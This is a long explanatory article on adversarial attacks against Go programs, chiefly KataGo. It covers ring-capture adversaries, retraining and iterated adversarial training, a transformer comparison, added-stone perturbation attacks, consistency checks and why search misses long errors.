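In one set of examples, Wu compared a closed ring with two versions in which the surrounding stones did not form a ring. The stones inside were trapped in all three. At the break, two stones of each colour met diagonally, which separated the ends of the ring. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed version and had no trouble with the other two.

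The result was the same whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were outside it or shared with the stones inside. Wu also added and removed liberties and eyes, and changed whether neighbouring groups were alive, without affecting who should win the race. None of these changes caused the large error, but adding the connection that closed the ring did.

These edits are good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, and they rule out the simpler explanation that KataGo cannot handle surrounded groups. They do not show that the network is counting anything, because a network that had learned to treat any closed ring as safe would pass and fail the same tests.

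Wu has some indirect evidence for the counting part. Years earlier, Wu had trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. When a long group had an eye at one end, these networks predicted that nearby stones would survive, but the effect faded further along the group. This suggests that information about eyes spreads along connected stones one step at a time. Wu put the chance that the explanation is broadly right at more than 70%, but acknowledged that it was definitely not proven when RobertJasiek questioned it.

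Wang and colleagues found that KataGo could also misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which complicates the counting explanation. If the network is counting round the ring, it must be able to count across some gaps, perhaps those where it predicts the owner will connect.

KataGo's late detection of the danger is harder to explain. Its input planes mark every group with three liberties or fewer, so the network receives the exact number well before the last move. Yet it often still predicts a win with high confidence until the ring is about to be captured. In those games, miscounting liberties can't be the whole problem. The network may be relying on a wrong count of eyes, or on an overall estimate of the group's strength that it formed despite the liberty input.

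### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations. They used pairs of boards that differed by one stone or two adjacent stones, so that the ring was closed on one board and broken on the other. Both boards in a pair had the same best move and the same surviving groups.

The clearest difference appeared in layer 26 of the 40-block network, where two or three of the 256 channels had different values across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. Earlier layers had nothing comparable. The difference was weaker when the ring really was safe. It disappeared in a pair of boards where the ring was already broken elsewhere, so the channels were not just responding to any changed stone.

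The researchers also compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training, including two final versions whose training included ring positions. The versions differed little in the early layers. The two retrained versions began to diverge after about layer 11, and more strongly from around layer 21. In layer 26, the same channels stood out.

The difference appears late, which is compatible with Wu's idea, since information would need many layers to travel round a large ring. But Wang and colleagues only compared activations. They did not copy activations from one board to the other, as Du did for Leela Zero's ladders, so we don't know whether these channels cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues thought the error might begin in an earlier layer.

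Copying the channels' activations from the broken board to the closed board would be a strong test of whether they cause the error. If they do, KataGo's evaluation should then reflect the danger. To test the counting hypothesis, researchers would have to find where the network stores its liberty and eye counts. If those counts were correct for rings that the network misjudges, the hypothesis would be wrong.

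An easier test would compare networks of different depths. According to the formula, double counting begins only once totals have travelled about halfway round the ring. A network with too few layers for totals to travel that far should not systematically overrate large rings, though it might misjudge them for other reasons.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began using ring positions as starting points for some of KataGo's self-play games. Wu chose the positions from the adversary's games and spent hours adding variations, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. At first, about 0.08% of games started from these positions. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring and Wu added those.

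Just before the retraining, the original adversary won all 50 test games against KataGo's largest network with KataGo using 200 visits. By May 2023, it won none of 50, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Early in the retraining, Wu noticed that KataGo had mainly improved in positions close to the capture. Wu expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions, since the network has to recognise a lost ring before it can learn to avoid the moves that lead to it.

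Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary started winning again, still with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later networks. Several researchers worked on both studies. The table gives the results with 4,096 visits for the victim and 600 for the adversary.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
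|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Original | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Original, trained further | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | May 2023 adversary, trained further | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | May 2023 adversary, trained separately against the May 2024 network | 75% |

The adversary in the last row learned to make KataGo build larger, oblong rings. The adversaries trained for different lengths of time and in different ways, so the rising percentages do not mean that KataGo was getting worse.

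The steps between the last two rows show that retraining worked against a known adversary but not against one trained further. In February 2024, Wu added training positions from the adversary that had won 65% of its games. That adversary won only 3% of its games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further against the new network, using less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. This produced the 75% win rate in the table.

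Pelrine could still beat the December 2023 network by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying the adversary that won 65% of its games, even with KataGo limited to 512 visits. With the method that uses larger rings, he won on the third attempt, when KataGo had 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It involves a much shorter sequence of moves.

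### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Ring positions made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training, and Wu had to select them. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method that needs no human selection. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained the victim against the current adversary, then the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and, to preserve its general strength, played the rest against itself.

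In every round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the current adversary. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly apart from its one trick. The victim could also still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds.

But new ones could still beat it. The ninth adversary, which the victim never trained against, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also trained a fresh adversary from an early version of the original one, before it had discovered rings. The fresh adversary discovered them too, and with less than 5% of the victim's training computation it won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had made the victim harder to beat when the victim searched more.

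The fresh adversary's rings contained pairs of stones separated by a gap of one point. This link is normally secure because the owner can still connect if the opponent plays in the gap. The adversary waited until the ring was almost out of liberties and then threatened to cut one of the links. The victim connected, filling one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captured everything. The victim could have saved itself by capturing any of several stones that the adversary had left in atari.

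Over the nine rounds, the adversaries varied the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Some left a large group inside, some a small one, and some included kos. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can usually save the ring by capturing the inside group in time, but the victim had to learn each variation largely from scratch.

The method also required a lot of computation from the defenders, most of it to find attacks to train on. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 days on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 282 for the victims.

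### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's explanation depends partly on how convolutional networks pass information from point to point. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it has less need to pass totals along a chain of stones. When people asked in 2023 whether a transformer would avoid the error, Wu thought it could go either way.

To test whether a network without convolutional layers would also be fooled, Tseng and colleagues replaced those layers in KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. It divided the board into two-by-two squares of points. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and trained the network from scratch through self-play, without any ring positions.

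The result was weaker than KataGo, but the researchers estimated that with 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans or slightly above. It won two of three games against professionals, losing the other after misplaying a complicated opening.

The original adversary, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer by capturing a ring, and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out.

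An edited position produced the same pattern Wu had found in KataGo. On an 11-by-11 board where Black was winning, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. Because the board was small, the error is unlikely to come from the network having too few layers to take in the whole position.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, but their experiment does not rule out that it contributes. They trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They also cite another group's finding that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional one, though not perfectly.

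The result also doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer could learn to pass totals between neighbouring points if that works in nearly every game. But it weakens the claim that the architecture forces the network to make this mistake, and makes the training games a more likely cause.

### Too many kinds of ring

In response to these experiments, Wu also emphasised the training games. Fights involving rings vary in many ways. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing against it, against a group outside, or both. Each group can have any number of liberties, and kos and approach moves further complicate the liberty count.

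Ordinary capturing races are as varied as rings, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn a reasonable amount. Wu thinks that too little of this knowledge carries over to rings, and that rings are too rare for the network to learn their many variations separately. An adversary needs to find only one variation that the network misjudges, and then has little reason to look for others. Retraining on that variation leaves the network's other misjudgments uncorrected.

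This accounts for the repeated pattern of a successful defence followed by a new attack. It also explains why the nine rounds did not help more. Almost a fifth of the victim's games were against an adversary, but at any one time most of the examples they provided were of the same kind.

Rarity does not explain why the network needs so many kinds of example, because a person who has understood one of these traps can defend against nearly all of them. If Wu is right about double counting, the network may lack the correct count that a general rule would need. Retraining might then add corrections for particular shapes without fixing the count. Wang and colleagues' finding that retraining barely changed the early layers is consistent with this but does not establish it.

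Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient attacks, so that a victim can train against a much wider variety of rings. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with training against a population of different opponents, which might discover ring attacks without a dedicated adversary.

The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024 and has 18 blocks. They did not test the larger 28-block networks that KataGo began releasing that month. KataGo's 2026 transformers also differ greatly from the one in the experiment, which was trained without ring positions, using 563 days of computation on one graphics processor. The May 2024 network was trained with the equivalent of more than 41,000 days. The 78% win rate therefore can't be applied to the current networks, and the switch to transformers is not by itself a reason to expect them to judge rings correctly.

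## How can one or two irrelevant stones cause a blunder?

KataGo can blunder after a change that has no bearing on any fight. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two wasted stones to positions that a program handled correctly, then looked for blunders. They found them in most of the games they tried, although KataGo had at most 50 visits a move in these tests. At least some of the blunders came from the changed record of recent moves, not from the stones.

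In another version of the paper, Lan and colleagues contrast these errors with ladders and long groups, which programs misjudge in ordinary positions. The errors described here start from a position the program has judged correctly.

### A missed capture

The paper's main example comes from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game. Black can kill many White stones by playing E1, on the bottom edge, and KataGo chooses this move. The researchers then added one Black and one White stone, at B19 and P1. B19 is on the opposite edge, and P1 is ten columns from E1.

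With the two stones added, KataGo at 50 visits plays E11 instead. This saves four Black stones but gives up the much larger capture, and probably the game. Even an amateur can tell that E1 is the right move. The search does not correct the mistake because the policy network's prior for E1 has become very small, and 50 visits are too few to discover that the move is good.

### What makes a stone meaningless

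Lan and colleagues call a move meaningless if it is worth about as much as a pass. Let $V(s)$ be the winning chance, from 0 to 1, of the player to move in position $s$. Let $F(s,a)$ be the position after one side adds stone $a$ and the other side passes, so the same player is still to move. The move $a$ is meaningless if

$$|V(s)-V(F(s,a))|\le 0.1$$

A one-stone perturbation adds a meaningless stone of either colour. A two-stone perturbation adds one stone of each colour, where each is meaningless by itself and the two together also leave the winning chance within 0.1 of its original value.

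The researchers also added stones only in settled territory, where people can usually confirm quickly that a stone is wasted. They counted a point as settled if KataGo's ownership prediction, which runs from −1 to 1, was above 0.8 or below −0.8. This restriction made blunders harder to find.

The tolerance of 0.1 means that a "meaningless" stone can still gain something. One such stone, at J3, could capture a Black stone at J2, but the gain was too small to affect who was winning.

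All these winning chances come from an examiner, a stronger program that stands in for the truth. The researchers used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. Since the added stones might fool the examiner too, they gave it a hint, the best move $a^*$ from the original position. The examiner evaluates the perturbed position $s'$ as usual, then evaluates the position after $a^*$, and the researchers keep the better result for the player to move:

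$$V_{\text{hint}}(s')=\max\{\,V(s'),\;1-V(s'+a^*)\,\}$$

We subtract because the opponent moves after $a^*$. Suppose the examiner also overlooks E1 and gives Black a 40% chance. If it gives White only an 8% chance once E1 is on the board, Black's value becomes 92%.

### What counts as an error

The researchers looked for two kinds of error. A value error is a wrong estimate of the winning chance. If $v$ is the tested program's estimate, the conditions are

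$$|v(s)-V(s)|\le 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |v(s')-V(s')|\ge \eta$$

The program must be nearly right before the perturbation and wrong by at least $\eta$ afterwards. The paper sets $\eta$ to 0.5 and 0.7 for most tests. At 0.5, if the examiner gives Black a 90% chance of winning in the perturbed position, the program must give Black 40% or less.

A policy error is a bad choice of move. The program's original choice must be within 0.15 of the best result according to the examiner, and its choice after the perturbation must reduce the winning chance by at least $\eta$. The original choice must also remain good in the perturbed position, and the new choice must be bad in the original one, so a human checker can compare the same two moves on both boards.

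### Searching for a single failure

The attack succeeds on a game if it finds one failure anywhere in that game. An average game had about 600,000 perturbed positions, far too many to check with an examiner that needs 800 visits for each. Lan and colleagues reduced the work in two ways.

First, they worked backwards from the end of the game. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, when fewer points were settled. So once the examiner finds a move meaningful in one position, the program can normally skip that move in all earlier positions. The paper proves this assuming that the order of moves does not matter and that the move actually played next was the best one with or without the extra stone.

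The second shortcut avoids most calls to the examiner. The perturbation may change the examiner's value by at most 0.1, and a value error requires the tested program to differ from the examiner by at least $\eta$. By the triangle inequality, every value error must therefore satisfy

$$|v(s')-V(s)|\ge\eta-0.1$$

Computing the left side requires only one new evaluation, by the tested network, because the examiner's value for the original position is already known. If the examiner rates the original position at 90% and $\eta$ is 0.5, the program can discard every perturbed position that the network rates above 50%. This filter removed more than 99% of the candidates.

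For policy errors, the program first checks whether the newly chosen move would have been bad in the original position. It runs the examiner on the perturbed position only after this check.

To find value errors in KataGo at the lower threshold, the attack used an average of 6,152 network evaluations and 68 examiner searches per game, or about 61,000 evaluations in all. Using the examiner on every candidate would have taken about 4.9 million.

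### Four programs without search

The researchers tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, a research program from Taiwan. They used 99 games from five sources, including AlphaGo Zero's self-play, AlphaGo's games against human champions and the finals of two professional tournaments. The table gives the percentage of games in which they found at least one error when the network ran without search. The first number in each cell is for one added stone and the second for two.

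| Program | Value error, 0.5 | Value error, 0.7 | Policy error, 0.5 | Policy error, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

The attack tried two stones only if one had failed, so the two-stone figure presumably includes games in which one stone was enough. Even at a threshold of 0.9, which requires an almost complete reversal, two stones caused KataGo's network to make a value error in 62% of games and a policy error in 48%.

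These percentages show that failures exist in nearly every game, not that a typical wasted stone causes one. The amount of searching needed to find them gives a better idea of how rare they are. At the lower threshold, the attack found a value error in CGI after an average of 40 network evaluations per game. It needed about 6,000 for KataGo, 11,000 for ELF OpenGo and 38,000 for Leela Zero. The effort therefore varied by a factor of more than 900, even though the success rates were all between 98% and 100%.

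KataGo, the strongest program, was the hardest to trick into a bad move. It won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits, and finding a policy error in it took seven or eight times as many evaluations as in the other programs. But Leela Zero's value network was more robust than KataGo's. A network's policy and value outputs can therefore differ in how easily they go wrong, even though they share most of their layers.

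The attack worked about as well on amateur games as on professional ones, but it succeeded least often overall on AlphaGo's games against human champions. Lan and colleagues suspected that games between very unequal players are harder to attack because the winner is obvious.

To test this, they had KataGo's 40-block network play a 20-block one. When the weaker network had only five visits, the one-stone policy attack at the 0.7 threshold failed in all 20 games. A policy error can occur only where one bad move can turn a likely win into a likely loss, and a very one-sided game may contain few such positions.

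### Up to 50 visits

Search made the attack much slower, so Lan and colleagues tested only KataGo, on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games at the 0.5 threshold. One visit means using the network without search.

| Visits | Value error, one stone | Value error, two stones | Policy error, one stone | Policy error, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
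| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

With two stones, the attack made KataGo choose a losing move in every game at up to 25 visits, and in 13 of the 19 games at 50 visits. With one stone, it succeeded in only four games at 50 visits. The researchers say the attack succeeded less often at 50 visits because a larger search is more likely to try the correct move. Finding the remaining errors also took more work, with KataGo searching an average of about 90,000 positions per game.

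According to the abstract, KataGo at 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of the games. But in the table, 58% is the rate for two-stone value errors, and the rate for losing moves is 68%. The difference is two games, since each game is about five percentage points.

A very small search was slightly worse than none at choosing moves. One-stone policy errors occurred in 16 of the 19 games with one visit and in all 19 with five. This may be because the search combines the policy with value estimates, which the perturbations distort more easily. But the difference is only three games, and the paper does not test this explanation.

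### What amateurs could confirm

The examiner might have misclassified relevant stones as irrelevant, or acceptable moves as mistakes. To check this, the researchers drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan.

The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the perturbations, and accepted the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. One of these was the capture at J2, where they had to count both sides' territory to see that the added stone did not change the result.

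The players also judged the bad moves. They recognised all the errors by networks without search as moves that turned a win into a loss, but only 70% of the errors by searching programs. Search tends to remove the clearest mistakes, and the rest can be hard to verify. In one example, KataGo with 100 visits abandoned a group it should have saved, but the amateurs struggled to work out the consequences.

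If the 70% figure also applied to KataGo's 13 failures at 50 visits, amateurs would recognise about nine of them. This is a rough estimate because the sample mixed search budgets. The players could also see the original board and its correct move, so the test does not show that they would have found the right move unaided.

### Added stones or altered history?

A perturbation puts extra stones on the board and adds two turns to the end of the game record. The added turns matter because the networks receive recent history as well as the current position. AlphaGo Zero's input, for example, covers the last eight positions.

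Lan and colleagues found that move history had a large effect in their main example. White's last real move was E3, two points from the capture at E1. When the network received E3 as the latest move apart from the added stones, it found E1 even without search. The extra stones were still at B19 and P1, so their presence alone could not have caused the blunder.

Wu gives a reason for this sensitivity in a passage quoted in Hoffmann's (2025) thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*. In self-play, a search that is much stronger than the network alone chose the recent moves, so the network can make better predictions by assuming they were good. Wu compares this to a program in a corridor with a good lever at one end and a bad one at the other. If a deep search has just decided to walk left, the network should probably continue left, even if it can't tell which lever is good.

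This assumption fails badly in the perturbed position. According to the record, Black could have made a huge capture but played elsewhere, and White then also played elsewhere instead of rescuing the stones. Two strong players would do this only if the capture were worth little, so it is reasonable for a network that relies on the record to give E1 a low prior.

Wu accepts that a search also visits lines full of bad moves, where the recent history is misleading, but thinks this does little harm because the program mainly needs accurate estimates along the best line of play. But a perturbation puts bad moves in the history before the search begins, so they affect even the best line.

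To reduce the dependence on recent moves, the researchers ran KataGo's network on each position twice, once with the normal move order and once with two earlier moves shifted to the end, and averaged the two sets of priors. On the same 19 games, one-stone policy errors without search fell from 84% to 58%, and two-stone errors fell from 100% to 89%. The drop in one-stone errors was larger than the drop from 25 visits of search.

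Some of the remaining errors may come from the averaging rather than the stones, because averaging keeps half of the original mistake. Suppose the normal order gives the bad move 90% and the good move 5%, and the changed order gives them 10% and 80%. The averages are 50% and 42.5%, so the bad move still ranks first even though the changed order corrected the mistake.

Averaging could also help for reasons unrelated to history. KataGo's analysis engine has a setting that averages the network's output over rotated and reflected boards, which can reduce noise in the policy, according to its documentation. The researchers did not report a comparison with that kind of averaging, so some of their improvement may come from the same noise reduction. They also tested the method only on policy errors.

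KataGo has an option to ignore the moves before the position being analysed. Researchers could use it to run a clearer test, comparing the original and perturbed boards without move history. Any error that appeared only on the perturbed board would then be due to the stones.

Even this test would have a drawback, because a network trained with history may judge a position less accurately without it. Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, found an example with the chess program Leela Chess Zero, in which Black could pin White's queen by moving a bishop to b4. The network gave this move a prior of 19.3% when it received the preceding moves and 0.31% when it received only the position.

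Cooke suspected that the network favoured moves to squares that the same player had just started to defend. Black's last move had defended b4 with a knight. When Black instead defended it with a pawn, the bishop move's prior was 18.4% with history and 0.74% without. After a knight move that did not defend b4, the prior was close to zero either way. Here the history helped, because with it the network gave more weight to a tactic that it otherwise missed.

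People who analyse their own games can follow KataGo's documentation, which advises users to enter the real moves if they know them. If they don't, it advises setting up the stones as a starting position instead of inventing a move order.

### Could it happen in a match?

An opponent can't create these exact positions alone. In the original position it is the tested program's turn, and the perturbation adds one turn for each side. The program would first have to pass or waste a stone, even though it has shown that it can find a good move there. An opponent might reach the same board by provoking wasted stones earlier in the game, but the recent move history would be different.

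Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. The later adversary that builds rings reaches its winning positions through ordinary play, but it exploits a different weakness.

The search budgets were also small. Fifty visits is about a thirtieth of the 1,600 that ELF OpenGo used in standard tests. In a Reddit thread posted by xutw21, one commenter said that programs in competitions usually use millions or tens of millions of visits a move. The researchers point out that other programs have reached superhuman strength with 50 visits, so the setting is not trivial. But results at 50 visits are weak evidence of how KataGo would play in a serious match, especially since the error rate was falling quickly between 25 and 50 visits.

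Using KataGo as both examiner and tested program is a further weakness, though it probably causes the method to miss errors more often than to record false ones. If the added stones also cause the examiner to misjudge the position, its value usually changes by more than 0.1, and the method discards the position. The method can therefore miss errors that persist after 800 visits and the hint. But if the examiner misjudges the original and perturbed positions in the same way, the method may record a false error. The human checks provide some protection against this, except where the amateurs could not judge the move.

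The method also works in NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal. Lan and colleagues used a different kind of verifier here, a weak traditional search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the tested network. Yet in 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack found a mistake that this program could identify.

### Tests that need no examiner

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for errors in chess programs without relying on a stronger program. It compares a program's evaluations of positions that must have the same value under the rules. For example, rotating a position with no pawns or castling rights doesn't change its value. If the program's evaluation changes substantially, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, though the comparison can't show which.

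They tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits on 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, rotations and reflections changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions, by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, and by more than 1.0 in fewer than 0.01%. A change of 1.0 on this scale is comparable to Lan and colleagues' lower threshold, because their scale runs from 0 to 1 and is half as wide.

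The chess results therefore provide an error rate that the Go study lacks, for positions that were not selected for being difficult. They also show how much selection matters, since a search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Increasing the number of visits eightfold cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

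Later studies applied similar tests to other kinds of model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses rotations, reflections and colour swaps to test how consistently language models evaluate chess positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack on models that predict sequences of moves. The attacker plays the legal move that makes the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Neither study repeats the added-stone test on KataGo, whose networks have changed greatly since 2022, so the old percentages should not be applied to its current versions.

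### Rare positions and retraining

Tests on small games, where the true value of every position can be computed, support the idea that networks misjudge positions they have seldom seen. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and checked its value network on every legal position. The program played perfectly, yet the network sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a winning position. Its errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never appeared in training.

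In some of these positions, the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. The standard training objective scores each output separately and does not require them to agree. Grupen and colleagues suggest that such inconsistencies may underlie the failures in Go. Their evidence comes from much simpler games, but perturbed positions are probably rare in Go self-play too, because strong players rarely waste moves in settled territory.

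They changed the training in two ways. The program sometimes chose moves using the value network instead of the search, which made the two outputs more likely to agree. For each training position, it also added the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped version whose value estimate differed most. Together, the changes reduced the average value error by up to 55% in the small games they tested.

For Go, Lan and colleagues propose training on the failures their attack finds. Because the attack runs automatically, it could supply many more examples than a person could select by hand. This training would probably not fix every failure. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says extra training examples corrected most of the misjudged ring positions but left rare "needle-in-a-haystack" weaknesses.

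Training on perturbed positions could also weaken the network in normal play. If the examples include wasted moves in the recent history, the network may learn to rely less on that history, which normally helps it predict good moves.

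## Why does search correct short errors better than long ones?

Search can correct a wrong evaluation only if it reaches a position that the network judges correctly, and does so while the player can still avoid the loss. The span of an error is the number of moves between the last move that could have prevented the loss and the loss itself. A small search often finds the problem in time when the span is one or two moves, but when it is twenty, the last chance may be gone before any visit has reached the capture.

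The ring in the corner diagram has a span of three, because White captures it three moves after Black's last chance to save it. In a capturing race with twelve liberties on each side, a player who wastes the first move loses the group 23 moves later. Ladders have no single last chance. The broken ladder in the earlier example fails 45 moves after White starts it. White can stop at any time before then, but every atari leaves another weak stone on the board.

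If the network recognises a loss before it happens, the search doesn't have to look as far ahead. With rings this helps little, because KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

### The horizon effect

Older programs that looked a fixed number of moves ahead had a cruder version of this problem, called the horizon effect. A chess program that searched eight moves deep could not detect a loss on the ninth. It might also make a pointless threat that the opponent had to answer, because the two extra moves pushed the loss out of range and improved the evaluation.

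KataGo's search has no fixed depth, and it looks further ahead along lines that the network favours than along others. It still plays delaying moves, though. Wang and colleagues selected ten positions from games that KataGo lost to an early version of their ring-building adversary, each at KataGo's last chance to win. In one of them, KataGo's first choice after 500,000 visits was still a move that only postponed the decision.

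### Four simplified models

Four features of the search make long errors harder to find than short ones. The models below hold constant some quantities that change during a real search, so they estimate the sizes of these effects only roughly.

Low priors delay the first look at a move. Under Wu's published rule, an untried move starts 0.2 behind the average once the search has tried moves holding nearly all the prior. Its exploration bonus has to make up the difference. If the tried moves all have about the same value, a move with prior $P$ waits for roughly

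$$N \approx \left(\frac{0.2}{1.1\,P}\right)^2$$

visits. A prior of 1% means a wait of about 330 visits, and a prior of 0.1% means about 33,000. These visits have to pass through the position where the move is possible. If that position is several moves down the tree and receives 1% of all visits, the whole search needs about 3.3 million before it tries the move once. KataGo's current settings explore more than this in large searches, so its waits are shorter.

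Search needs many visits to read a long line to the end, even when the right moves have high priors. Suppose the correct move receives a fixed share of the visits at each step of a forced line. If that share is 90%, about 1 visit in 560 reaches the end of a 60-move line, and if it is 70%, about 1 in 2 billion does. Each visit also adds only one new position to the tree, so the search has to follow the line again for every further move. The table includes this delay.

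| Forced moves | Visits before the end first appears, 90% share | Visits before the end first appears, 70% share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 13 | 55 |
| 23 | 100 | 12,000 |
| 60 | 5,600 | 6.6 billion |

The two columns are nearly the same for three moves but differ by a factor of more than a million for 60 moves, so how far ahead a search can read depends heavily on how well the policy network predicts forced replies.

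The search values a move by averaging the evaluations from all its visits, so early mistakes still affect the average after the search finds the refutation. If the first 500 visits give the move a 0.9 chance of winning and every visit after the refutation is found gives 0.1, it takes another 500 visits to bring the average down to 0.5. The search uses an average because single evaluations are noisy, and taking the best or worst one would often select an error.

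If the program has a good alternative, it can switch moves before the refuted move's average falls to 0.5. If another move stands at 0.85, the refuted move falls behind it after 34 bad results. In the ring games, KataGo gives many moves a winning chance above 99%, so a few bad results should be enough to change its choice. But the next candidate may also fail to save the ring, and the search then has to find the refutation again.

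Finally, the order of moves often makes no difference in a capturing race, but an ordinary search tree stores every order separately. Suppose Black and White have six liberties each, Black moves first, and one of Black's liberties is an eye that White can fill only last. Black can fill White's liberties in 6! = 720 orders, and White can fill Black's five outside liberties in 5! = 120 orders before Black captures on move 11. A tree containing all 86,400 equivalent games has about 334,000 positions, of which only 924 are distinct.

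Such duplicates usually multiply exponentially with depth, according to *Montecarlo Graph search*, a page of notes on an essay by Wu. The essay, *Monte-Carlo Graph Search from First Principles* (2024), shows how to merge them correctly, which is harder than it looks. Czech, Korus and Kersting had already adapted the idea to programs of this type in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2021).

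According to KataGo's release notes, merging adds between zero and almost 100 rating points, depending on the hardware and thinking time. For the six-liberty race, it could reduce the work by a factor of about 360. With twelve liberties on each side, the same arrangement has about 19 quadrillion move orders and 2.7 million different positions. Merging saves far more there, but a search that explored every order would still need millions of visits. A policy network that consistently preferred one order would avoid most of this work, with or without merging.

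### From a pass to a gift

Attacks on KataGo provide a rough natural experiment, because researchers used similar methods to find errors with very different spans.

The shortest error is the one that Wang and colleagues' first adversary learned to exploit. KataGo passes while it is behind under the computer scoring rules, the adversary passes in reply, and the game ends, so the loss comes one move after the error. KataGo lost practically every game without search and 15% with 8 visits, and the trick no longer worked at 32 visits. Even a program that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but it had little success once KataGo had 4 visits.

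The "gift" attack, which Tseng and colleagues found in KataGo's December 2023 network, has a slightly longer span. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture. In the diagram, V is a victim stone, A is an adversary stone, and the three points lie side by side in a space next to one of the adversary's dead groups.

```
Before the gift                     . V .
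The victim adds a stone             V V .
The adversary captures both         . . A
The victim recaptures (illegal)     . V .
```

The recapture would restore the board position from before the gift. These games use positional superko, which forbids repeating a position regardless of whose turn it is. The adversary therefore gets another turn and uses it to complete a second eye, which revives the dead group.

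*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which this happened twice. KataGo made the first fatal gift on move 344. The adversary captured the two stones on move 345 and secured its group on move 347, so the span was three moves. The same sequence began on the other side of the board at move 366 and decided the game.

KataGo gains nothing from the gift even if it can recapture. The network also receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, but this comes too late to help, because the forbidden recapture becomes relevant only after the adversary has taken the stones. Wu found that changing the superko rule made no difference to the network's outputs in these positions. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from ordinary games, where the same shape is usually harmless and the version of superko almost never matters.

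The gift adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply beyond about 1,000. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand with rings, also won with the gift attack when KataGo had one visit. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could set up the shapes but failed because KataGo did not offer the gift.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack has conflicting requirements. KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift as worth taking, but not enough to find the adversary's reply. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead; otherwise it keeps searching locally and finds the problem. A ring attack has no such conflict, because it works better the less KataGo searches near the ring.

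### What happens as KataGo searches more

The table collects the published win rates for the main adversaries. The adversary that used the passing trick made 200 visits a move, and the others made 600. Converting the win rates to rating points makes them easier to compare. A win rate $p$ corresponds to a rating difference of

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last column gives the average number of rating points KataGo gained against each adversary when its visits doubled. It is blank where there are too few win rates, or they are too close to 100%, for a useful estimate.

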